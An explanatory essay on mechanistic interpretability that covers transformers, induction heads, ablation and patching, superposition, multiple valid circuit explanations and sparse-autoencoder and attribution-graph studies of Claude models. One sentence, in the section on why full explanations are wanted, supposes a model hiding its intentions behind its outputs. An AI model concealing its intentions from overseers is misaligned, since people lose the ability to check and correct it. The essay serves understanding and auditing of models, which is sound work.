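# Why large language models resist full mechanistic explanation: training data, optimisation and scale

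## What it would mean to explain a language model, and how one is made

Large language models are neural networks that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain how a network does this by identifying the computations that its internal numbers carry out. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Researchers have explained parts of many models this way, but nobody has fully explained a production model, meaning one built for wide public or commercial use.

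Three reasons are most often given for why large language models resist full mechanistic explanation. Researchers do not control the data a model learns from, its inner structure depends partly on choices about optimisation (the procedure that sets its internal numbers), and it is very large. How good these reasons are depends on what a model consists of, how it is made and what would count as explaining it.

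### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. Each position in the text then has its own running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back to it. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel, since all information passed between layers goes through it and it does no processing itself.

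A layer has an attention half and an MLP half (for "multi-layer perceptron", also known as the feed-forward block). Leaving out some rescaling steps, a layer does this to the stream x:

x′ = x + Attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Every step is an addition, so the final vector at a position equals the original token vector plus everything the layers added to it. This greatly helps researchers analyse the model, because they can ask how much each component contributed to the output.

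Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. A head computes a "query" vector at the current position and a "key" vector at that position and each earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets. The head then copies a weighted mix of information from those positions into the current one. Where a head reads from and what it copies depend on separate sets of parameters.

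The MLP half works on each position separately and consists of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream, w·x, and passes it through a nonlinear function φ to get its activation, a = φ(w·x). It then multiplies a fixed output vector by this activation and adds the result to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities.

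GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use for experiments, has 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads and 3,072 neurons, for a total of 144 heads and 36,864 neurons. GPT-3 has 96 layers. A transformer's weights stay fixed after training, but the model computes new activations for each input.

### How training makes a model

Training sets a language model's weights, which start out random rather than being written by hand. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss for one prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so the loss is higher when the prediction is worse. An automatic calculation then finds the gradient, which shows how a small change to each weight would change the loss. The optimiser uses the gradient to update the weights. The simplest rule, stochastic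 gradient descent (SGD), subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights; Adam and Muon are more elaborate rules. The process then repeats with fresh text. Each update uses a whole batch of predictions, so a large model makes trillions of predictions during training but far fewer updates. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares the researchers' role to that of a gardener watching a tomato plant grow.

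Training also depends on chance, because a random seed fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained the GPT-2 small design eight times with an ordinary recipe, changing only those two things. Five runs ended with a perplexity between 19.0 and 19.7. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. Oskin counted the other three runs, which ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5, as failures.

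A production model then goes through post-training, which adjusts the weights from the first stage through more rounds of the same kind of loop, using example conversations and human judgements of the model's answers.

The instructions for making a neural network are much shorter than a full description of the trained network. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, pointed out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, its owners have every weight and can compute every activation, so in one sense they have a complete description, but they still cannot explain how the network tells a cat from a dog.

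### Features, circuits and the induction head

To turn a model's numbers into an explanation, researchers need units that mean something. One such unit is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents, often taken to be a direction in its activations. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the token "dog", from which a model may extract features such as "animal" and "pet". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, adds a causal condition to the definition: changing a feature should change the associated behaviour. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things, so researchers can't simply treat each neuron as one feature. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network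 represents more features than it has dimensions.

A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one behaviour. The best-known example is the induction head and its helper, two attention heads in successive layers that together predict how a repeated sequence will continue. If token A was followed by token B earlier in a text, B is a good guess for the next token when A appears again. In Rai and colleagues' example, the surname "Dursley" splits into "D", "urs" and "ley", so the model should predict "urs" after a second "Mr D".

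1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the position just before it and copies over which token stood there. The residual stream at B now carries two facts: this token is B, and the one before it was A.
2. In the second layer, the induction head forms its query at the second A from the current token. It forms its keys from the copied information, in other words from what preceded each position. The best match is the position of B, because A preceded it.
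3. The induction head copies the identity of B from there to the end of the text, in a form that raises the logit of B.

One layer is not enough because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, B and the second A share no information until some head has moved it. The mechanism follows a rule rather than looking up stored word pairs. Elhage and colleagues fed a two-layer model sequences of random tokens repeated three times, which resemble nothing in its training text, and the heads still attended to the right places. Induction heads are one way a model can do in-context learning, which means using examples in the prompt to do a task without changing its weights.

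### Testing an explanation by intervening

A plausible explanation of what an attention head does is still a hypothesis. Researchers can test it by ablation, which means removing or overwriting a component and observing how the output changes. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave Qwen2.5 models artificial token sequences to predict, then replaced the output of every induction head with zeros. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters (weights) dropped to chance. The 3-billion model did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little or no effect. Without that control, the drop might have shown only that damaged models perform badly.

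Activation patching is subtler. It copies an activation from one run of a model into another. In the example in *PatchLens* (2026), the source prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and the target prompt is "The Colosseum is in", completed with "Rome". The experimenter runs both, then runs the target prompt a second time with one activation, at one layer and one position, overwritten by its value from the source run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried the information that separates the two cases. A common score is

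(patched − target) / (source − target),

where each term is some measure of the output, such as the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". If that difference is −4 on the target prompt, +4 on the source prompt and +2 after patching, the patch has recovered three quarters of the effect. The literature also knows the technique, or close variants of it, as causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note.

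Both methods can mislead. The Eiffel Tower patch cannot reveal machinery that the two prompts share, such as the part that makes the model name a city at all. Ablation can make an important component look unnecessary, because when researchers switch off one component, others sometimes change their behaviour and perform its function, which Quanta Magazine reports as "emergent self-repair". Ideally a circuit would be small, necessary (the behaviour fails without it) and sufficient (the behaviour survives with everything else overwritten). According to Barez and colleagues, circuits rarely meet all three criteria and typically explain 60 to 80% of the variance in the behaviour.

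### Levels of explanation

The most useful definition of understanding here is a practical one, by which someone understands a network's mechanisms when they know them well enough to predict what the network will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical aim with it. Researchers work towards this by splitting the network into parts (decomposition), proposing what each part does and how the parts interact (description), and testing the proposal (validation). If the proposal fails, they return to an earlier step. Decomposition was easy for induction heads because the architecture is already divided into attention heads. In other cases, researchers disagree about what the right parts are.

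The least ambitious goal is to explain one behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, finds that the field's strongest evidence is at this level, for well-scoped phenomena such as induction. Even a single prediction can have several correct explanations, depending on the question. Oskin's main model has about 46,000 components, counting neurons and the separate channels of each head, and 53 of them carry 90% of a typical prediction. Removing 13 changes the answer. Eight are enough to produce it when all other components at that position are set to zero and those at earlier positions are left intact. Even the textbook cases are not fully settled. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second type of induction head that copies whole words or concepts. When they ablated the token-copying heads, models paraphrased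 text that they would otherwise have repeated verbatim.

A more demanding goal is to describe many parts of a model, for example by labelling the features that a sparse autoencoder (a second network trained to break activations into simpler pieces) extracts from it. A long list of labels can still leave open how the parts combine. Oskin calls a component legible if one can state what drives it and what it produces, but calls a model legible only if one can follow the connections from the input to the output token. Elhage and colleagues met a related difficulty with transformers that have a single attention layer and no MLPs. They could write out every path from input to output, so nothing about the algorithm remained a mystery, but they compared the result to a database that one can query at will and that is far too big to hold in one's head.

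A full explanation here means an account of a whole network good enough to predict its behaviour on any input. People disagree about how to make this exact. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who wants the field to aim for full explanation, concedes in *An ambitious vision for interpretability* (2025) that no watertight definition exists. *AlgZoo* (January 2026), from the theoretical research group ARC, defines an explanation numerically, as an estimate of the model's loss deduced from its structure without running it on samples. The estimate must meet a strict standard to count as full understanding. *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) proposes an easier intermediate target, which is a deduced estimate at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. Even that can be surprisingly hard to reach for models with dozens to hundreds of parameters.

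A commenter on Gao's post doubted that the goal is attainable, arguing that reality is very detailed, a model takes in much of that detail, and no human can hold that much in mind. Answering one question at a time does not help, in the commenter's view, because being certain of an answer requires an argument that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it. This seems right if the goal is for one person to understand the model. It applies less to ARC's version, where an algorithm could produce the estimate and nobody would need to grasp the whole, though ARC grants that "interpretability" may then be the wrong word.

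### Why anyone wants a full explanation

Behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one, since the right prompt may not have been tried. Barez and colleagues list ruling out a capability among the cases that call for mechanistic analysis, along with detecting intentions that a model's outputs conceal and giving guarantees that hold beyond the inputs tested. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* argues that explanation at the finest grain rests on fewer assumptions but has a much longer path from details to complex behaviour. Gao compares the difference to that between debugging a program with print statements and using a debugger, and adds that knowing why a safety method works gives some idea of whether it will keep working on future systems.

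None of this shows that complete explanations would be worth the effort. Barez and colleagues observe that much of the field relies on the largely untested assumption that understanding a model makes it safer. Plenty of useful work, such as detecting or steering a particular behaviour, needs only a partial explanation.

### Confounds and the three obstacles

A confound is an uncontrolled factor that varies along with the one under study, so that nobody can tell which of them produced an effect. For example, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed models through training and found that induction heads form during the same short, early period in which in-context learning sharply improves. The heads may cause the improvement, or the models may have just become able to combine the work of several layers, which produces both the heads and other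 mechanisms that cause the improvement. Watching more models would not settle which explanation is right. So Olsson and colleagues made a single change to the architecture that let each token's key blend with the key of the token before it, which allows even a one-layer model to form an induction head. In-context learning then appeared in one-layer models, where it had been almost absent. They cautioned against inferring much about large models from this result.

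The first obstacle is training data. A production model learns from a vast body of text that outside researchers did not choose and usually cannot inspect, so they can seldom trace an odd feature to its cause, let alone remove that cause and retrain the model. Access to the data would not solve a deeper problem, which is that what a model learns may not reduce to a few rules. Lillicrap and Kording note that three rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe without losing, although the game can unfold in 255,168 ways, but that nobody knows a compact way to evaluate positions in Go. Knowledge of the world looks more like Go. No short principle implies that balloons are made of rubber or foil, or that children and clowns often hold them. If most of what a network contains is like this, its full explanation may be about as long as the list of things it has learned.

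A model's weights depend on the optimiser, its settings and the random seed as well as on the data and the loss. Two models that perform equally well might therefore work differently inside, and an explanation of one might not apply to the other. Some of the structure researchers find could come from accidents of the training run rather than from the task. The field is poorly placed to judge this because, as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) remarks, it has generally prioritised describing the mechanisms that networks learn over explaining how and why they form.

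The third obstacle is scale. Large models have billions or even trillions of parameters, and their components interact, so the number of possible circuits grows much faster than the number of components. If this only adds work, automation might help. Scale would be a more serious obstacle if large models also worked in ways that small ones do not. This is hard to test because a larger model has usually also been trained on more data and under different settings, which makes the effects of size hard to separate from those of training data and optimisation.

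## Theory: why a trained network need not have one readable structure

The training loss depends only on a network's predictions, so training does not reward a readable network over a tangled one that makes the same predictions. Theorists have worked out some consequences of this in networks small enough to analyse on paper or search exhaustively. A network can represent many features with the same few neurons, and several incompatible explanations can fit one network equally well.

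### Superposition in a toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the first clear demonstration that a network can learn to represent more features than it has dimensions. They made up their own data, so they knew exactly what the features were. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the n numbers into a smaller number m and then restore them:

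h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone, and b is a list of adjustable constants called biases. Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that stands for feature i in the smaller space. The entries of WᵀW are the overlaps Wⱼ·Wᵢ, so they show how much feature i leaks into the reading of feature j. The loss is

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

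where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i costs.

Without the ReLU, the network does best by giving each of the m most important features its own dimension and dropping the rest. With the ReLU, it does the same as long as the features are dense, meaning usually active. As they become sparser, it starts to store extra features in overlapping directions. Storing a feature lowers the loss, but overlap with other features raises it. Sparsity reduces the second effect because rarely active features seldom interfere with each other. When only one feature is active, negative overlaps add nothing to the loss, because the ReLU sets the negative outputs they produce to zero.

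Elhage and colleagues trained the network on five features of varying importance, with two hidden dimensions (m = 2). On dense data it stored the two most important features at right angles and left out the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. They also varied sparsity and importance in a network with two features and one hidden dimension. The second feature was either missing, stored in superposition or given the whole dimension, with sharp boundaries between the three outcomes.

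Sparsity is a property of the data, so in this model the data largely determine whether superposition appears. Text seems to contain many sparse features. For example, language models encode facts about people with only a modest public presence, who presumably come up in fewer than one in a million tokens.

### Five features in two dimensions

The pentagon is simple enough to work through by hand. Take five unit vectors 72 degrees apart. The overlap of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for vectors 144 degrees apart. If only feature 1 is active, at full strength, then WᵀWx is

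(1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31).

The ReLU removes the two negative entries. Adding a bias of −0.31 to every entry also brings the two neighbours down to zero, which leaves (0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0). Only the right feature remains, but it is too weak. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* that rescaling W and b fixes this, because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive constant multiplies its output by the same constant. Lengthening the vectors by a factor of 1.20 and multiplying the bias by 1.45 brings the output back to 1. The output is exact only for a feature at full strength, and a feature at half strength comes out at 0.28 instead of 0.5.

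Two active features are harder to recover. With unit vectors again, suppose neighbouring features 1 and 2 are both on. Each has a value of 1 + 0.31 before the bias, which subtracts the 0.31, and all the other values are negative, so the output is correct. Now suppose features 1 and 3 are on instead. Each has a value of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which the bias pushes below zero, so both disappear from the output. Feature 2, which lies between them, is off in the input but gets 0.31 from each, so after the bias it appears in the output at 0.31. A better decoder would not help, because vectors 1 and 3 add up to 0.62 times vector 2, so h is the same as if feature 2 alone were on at 0.62.

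At 90% sparsity, two or more of the five features are active on only about 8% of inputs, and half of all pairs are neighbours, so this failure is rare enough to be worth the extra storage. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, so larger spaces have room for far more features. Ivanitskiy and colleagues studied a version of the model with d dimensions and n features, each either on or off. They proved that the network can almost always identify a random set of active features if the set contains at most on the order of d/log n features. They guarantee that it can identify every possible set only up to about √d active features.

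Superposition makes it hard to read a network neuron by neuron. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Each neuron served one feature when the features were dense, but every neuron was highly polysemantic when they were very sparse, even though the function was just as simple. Polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition, because random initialisation can also produce them. Elhage and colleagues suggest thinking of such a network as a noisy simulation of a larger one in which every feature has its own neuron. On that view, the readable structure does exist but has to be recovered. They could also remove superposition from their toy models by penalising activity in the hidden layer, but this increased the loss.

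The standard toy model treats features as independent, but words in a text are correlated. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) had networks compress records of which words appear in passages of internet text. When words tended to occur together, the networks arranged the words' directions so that the overlap between them helped to reconstruct the words. This produced clusters of related words and circular arrangements, both of which researchers had seen in real language models but could not explain with the standard picture. This use of overlap was more common in networks trained with weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small. So even in a toy model, the layout of the features depends on correlations in the data and on a training setting.

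### Several explanations of one network

Even if one could find all the features, there might still be more than one account of what the network does with them. Some of this freedom is harmless because it only relabels the parts of an explanation without changing its content. For example, swapping two neurons in an MLP layer, together with their input and output weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. So does doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and halving its output weights. Elhage and colleagues note a similar freedom in word vectors, where applying any invertible transformation M to the vectors and M⁻¹ to the weights that read them gives an identical model.

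Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found a more serious ambiguity. They asked whether the field's tests for a good explanation pick out only one, and they chose networks small enough to check the candidates exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. There are several logical ways to compute this. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check for "A without B" and "B without A" separately and accept either.

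They searched in two ways, matching two habits of the field. The circuit-first search looks for a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour and then interprets it:

1. Run every possible subnetwork alone, with everything else deleted, and keep those that compute XOR perfectly. There were 85.
2. For each of these, find every way of labelling its neurons with logic gates that is consistent with their activations. There were 535.8 on average, or 45,543 in total.

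In the algorithm-first search, researchers propose an algorithm and look for a place in the network where it might be running. In a test similar to activation patching, they change an intermediate value in the algorithm, make the corresponding change to the neurons thought to hold that value, and check whether the algorithm and the network still give the same output. Méloux and colleagues tried only two candidate algorithms. Both passed perfectly, and together they could be mapped onto the network in 159 different ways.

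As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. If anything, these counts are too low, because the search skipped the denser circuits. Preferring the simplest explanation did not remove the ambiguity.

In one experiment, however, the number of explanations fell when a network of fixed size had to learn several logic gates at once, at least up to four gates. Spare capacity seems to be part of the problem, since learning more gates leaves less of it.

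The counts also depend on how strict the tests are. XOR has only four possible inputs (the experiments added some noise), so a subnetwork can produce the right outputs without computing them as the full network does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a stricter standard, under which an explanation must match the model's activations at every layer as well as its outputs. That would probably eliminate many of the 85 circuits, since deleting neurons changes the values that the remaining ones receive. Méloux and colleagues also recommend criteria that account for all of a network's internal states. Looser tests can admit far more explanations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that if the translation between network and algorithm can be arbitrarily complicated, then under reasonable assumptions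 any network can be matched to any algorithm. It concludes that such matching is uninformative without some assumption about how models encode information. The usual assumption is that features are directions.

Several groups have since looked for the same ambiguity in pretrained language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports a fairly mild form, in which structurally different circuits perform the same function, in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters from Pythia, an open research family. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports a more troubling form, in which varying choices that an analyst could reasonably make either way produced circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took groups of neurons in three model families and tested every subset of each group. Alternative explanations were common when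 the model was unsure of its answer, and less so when it was confident. The ablation method also mattered, since setting neurons to zero and substituting resampled values led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons.

### What a single part can reveal

Researchers often begin by examining one component, such as a head's attention pattern, because it is easy to plot. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) used strings of brackets to study how far this can mislead. In a Dyck language, brackets of several types must nest properly, so "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. The textbook way to check this is to keep a stack of unmatched opening brackets and compare each closing bracket with the top one. Earlier work had found attention heads that appear to do this by attending to the last unmatched bracket.

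Wen and colleagues proved that a transformer need not work this way. They considered two-layer models whose first layer passes on only the type and nesting depth of each bracket. Under mild conditions, such a model can predict perfectly on strings of any length only if a matched pair of brackets has no net effect on later predictions, which they call the balance condition. If a matched pair did leave some trace, repeatedly inserting that pair into a string would make the accumulated trace outweigh the information about which bracket is still open, and the model would get the next closing bracket wrong.

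Very different attention patterns meet this condition. One is uniform attention, where a head gives equal weight to every position so far. Matched pairs cancel in the average, leaving only the unmatched opening brackets, and the MLP can then use their depths to work out which came last. A model can therefore solve the task even though a plot of its attention pattern would show nothing about nesting.

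They proved a similar result about weights. Given a large enough transformer with random weights, setting some of the weights to zero is very probably enough to approximate any given smaller transformer. So for any single weight matrix, there are two networks that share that matrix but do different things.

To test whether training produces the odd solutions that the proof shows are possible, Wen and colleagues also trained models on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, using two bracket types. All the models predicted the closing bracket with at least 97% accuracy, and most had attention patterns that did not look like a stack. Across 40 random initialisations, the average squared difference between two models' attention patterns on a test string was 2.20, not far below the 2.85 expected from patterns drawn at random. Fixing the form of the first layer reduced this difference to 0.24, so the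 variation between solutions depends heavily on how tightly the architecture constrains them.

This result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It concerns methods that examine one part of a network in isolation, and Wen and colleagues say it does not contradict work on whole circuits. The balance condition is itself a simple, readable statement about the whole network rather than individual heads, and it covers solutions whose attention patterns have almost nothing in common.

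### Complex systems and explanatory optimism

Some critics think the search for mechanisms is misguided from the start. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that he believed the field was on track towards something like a precise MRI of a model's inner workings. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, replied that large models are complex systems, with huge numbers of components connected by weak nonlinear links. Meteorologists and psychologists look for regularities at a higher level than individual molecules or neurons, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers should do the same by studying patterns of activity across many neurons.

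They argue more specifically that an advanced model probably can't be compressed into an explanation that a person can use. Its weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation might be a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, the model could probably have been far smaller. Keeping only the main patterns shortens the description but omits the edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer and where safety problems often arise.

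Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answers that neural networks ought to be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Potts adds that biologists have not given up on understanding living things. This argument is only partly convincing, because people designed the architecture and training procedure but not the algorithms that training produced, and full access to the weights has not been enough to explain those algorithms. Potts also concedes that current methods may not deliver the insights the field needs.

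A better reply is that a network can be understood without being summarised in a paragraph. Engineers understand large computer programs that nobody could summarise in a paragraph without loss, because they can look up one part at a time and rely on it behaving as described. A network could be understood the same way if it has parts like that. An essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability articles, describes the hope of finding something similar at a larger scale, with features falling into families so that one description covers many of them. Its examples come mostly from vision models, because superposition has made such structure much harder to find in language models. Leo Gao, in *An ambitious vision for interpretability*, points to progress in finding circuits that are both simpler and more faithful.

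The argument about edge cases also applies to the alternative that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer, since a high-level description leaves out exceptions too. Researchers can also work in both directions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) draws on philosophers of science who hold that finding a mechanism means looking "down, around and up", with evidence from behaviour guiding the search for parts. The compression argument still holds for a full explanation, which cannot leave out the exceptions.

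Even a complete list of a model's parts would be little use if people could not understand what the parts represent. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a model's concepts "alien" if they matter to its behaviour but humans could not understand them with any amount of effort or translation. They call the hope that few or no such concepts exist explanatory optimism. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence within some class, given enough time, good explanations and tools such as external memory, while in its weak form they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the field needs at least the weak form to be true, but they don't argue that it is true, and they leave the proof and the exact definition of the class to others.

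### From small proofs to real models

The toy models establish that certain things can happen in a neural network. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), a study of features in the production model Claude 3 Sonnet, says only that toy networks showed superposition occurs "in at least some situations". Elhage and colleagues expected superposition, and the mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons, to carry over to real networks, but were much less sure about the pentagons and other geometry. They mainly checked the toy models' predictions against existing observations. For instance, polysemantic neurons should be more common where features are rarer, and they are more common in the later layers of the image model InceptionV1, which detect rarer things. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because nobody has a list of a real model's true features to compare against. Researchers still dispute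 whether superposition explains what they see in real networks.

Theory also doesn't clearly predict whether the ambiguity that Méloux and colleagues found would persist in production models. In their experiments, networks with more components had more valid explanations, while networks with more to learn had fewer. A production model has vastly more components and vastly more to learn. They checked one larger network and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, but it had only one easy task, telling handwritten zeros from ones. They admit that the problem might disappear in large language models, but argue that anyone who thinks so should show why.

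We can still predict what a network will do when it has several explanations. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities but give identical predictions, and Méloux and colleagues accept that this kind of plurality may be fine for practical purposes. Prediction becomes a problem when the explanations agree on every input anyone has tried but disagree on others. Wen and colleagues' bracket models did well on strings like those in training but much less well on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, so they had not learned the general rule. Someone who had studied only the shorter strings could easily have concluded that they had.

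## Case studies inside production models

In a production model, researchers have to find the features before they can work out how those features interact. Their main tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder takes an activation vector h from one place in the model. Its encoder turns h into a much longer list f, with one entry per feature, and its decoder tries to rebuild h from that list:

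f = ReLU(Eh + b)

ĥ = Df + c

Each column of the matrix D is the direction of one feature, and f gives the weight of each direction in the sum. Training adjusts E, D and the biases b and c to minimise

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

over activations from a large amount of text. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which makes active features costly, and λ sets the balance between the two. (The columns of D need a fixed length, or the autoencoder could dodge the penalty by shrinking f and enlarging D.) Some designs drop the penalty and simply keep the k largest entries of f.

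Researchers label a feature by reading the passages on which it is most active. The loss rewards only accurate and sparse reconstruction, so a feature may not mean anything to people, and the model may not use it. The autoencoder also almost never reconstructs h exactly, and the remainder, h − ĥ, has no interpretation.

Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in that layer's activations. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers held it at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. The study was the first good evidence that the method works on a production model, but a dictionary for one layer doesn't show how earlier layers computed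 the features or what later layers do with them.

### A control with random networks

Nobody can read through millions of features, so researchers usually have a language model label each one and then test how well the label predicts where the feature is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether such scores can distinguish a trained network from an untrained one.

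They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies of the same models. Some copies had the models' weights from before training, and others had weights redrawn at random with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. In a further control, they gave the trained model a new random vector for every token, so a repeated word had a different vector each time. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote a label for each feature. The Llama model then used the label to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were those on which the feature was active.

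At 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and randomised models overlapped, while the control with random token vectors scored near chance. The gap between the trained and randomised models was wider at the smallest sizes, where the randomised copies scored lower.

One hypothesis from Heap and colleagues is that a random network can have features with good labels because text is already sparse, since any particular word is rare, and random layers may preserve that sparsity. A feature that is active only on the word "dog" is easy to label in any network. The researchers also leave open the possibility that random layers add sparse structure of their own. They did find a difference in later layers, where features responded to a wider range of tokens in trained models but stayed tied to one or a few in randomised models.

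A high average score for feature labels does not show that a dictionary has captured what a model learned. Interventions can still support claims about single features. Amplifying the Golden Gate Bridge feature changed Sonnet's writing in a way that matched the label, which could not happen in a random network because its output is noise. But testing features causally is much slower than scoring labels in bulk.

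### Replacement models and attribution graphs

To get from features to circuits, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, changed what the second network predicts. An autoencoder rebuilds its own input, while their cross-layer transcoder imitates the work of the MLPs. Its features read the residual stream x at one layer and help to predict the MLP output y at that layer and all later ones. For layer l,

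a(l) = JumpReLU(E(l) x(l))

ŷ(l) = Σ D(k→l) a(k), summed over all layers k up to l.

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training the transcoder balances reconstruction error against a sparsity penalty. Substituting it for the MLPs gives a replacement model, which computes with features instead of neurons.

The replacement only partly reproduces the original model. In a small 18-layer research model, it predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, about 235 of which were active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%.

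These errors build up from layer to layer, so Ameisen and colleagues correct them separately for each prompt. They run the original model, record the error e = y − ŷ at every layer and position, and add it to the transcoder's output. They also copy the original model's attention patterns and rescaling factors and hold them fixed. The final output then matches the original model's exactly, but the correction would guarantee this however bad the transcoder was, so the match is not evidence of the transcoder's quality.

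With these things fixed, features affect each other linearly. The influence of feature s on a later feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

the activation of s times the total weight of the paths from s to t. An attribution graph draws every such influence as an arrow, from the prompt's tokens through the features to the predicted token. The errors appear in the graph too, as nodes with arrows going out and none coming in. They affect the answer, but nobody can say what they represent or where they came from.

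The graph for a short prompt can have millions of arrows. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold while losing 20% of the explained behaviour, but often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. Researchers then group related features by hand to make a diagram people can follow.

### Three cases from Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used these graphs to study Haiku. In the simplest example, Haiku is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and answers "Austin". The graph showed two paths to this answer. In one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to favour "Austin". The other ran directly from Dallas to Austin, as would be expected if Haiku had memorised the answer as a phrase.

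They then intervened on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, left the features for naming a capital largely unchanged, and made the model name other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

In another case, Haiku wrote a line ending in "rabbit" to rhyme with a first line ending in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began, although Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to settle on a rhyme only at the last word. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature there, Haiku wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". Injecting a feature for "green" changed the final word only when they injected it at the line break. They found such planning features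 in about half of the poems they examined, and could not tell whether the model had not planned the others or the transcoder had missed the planning.

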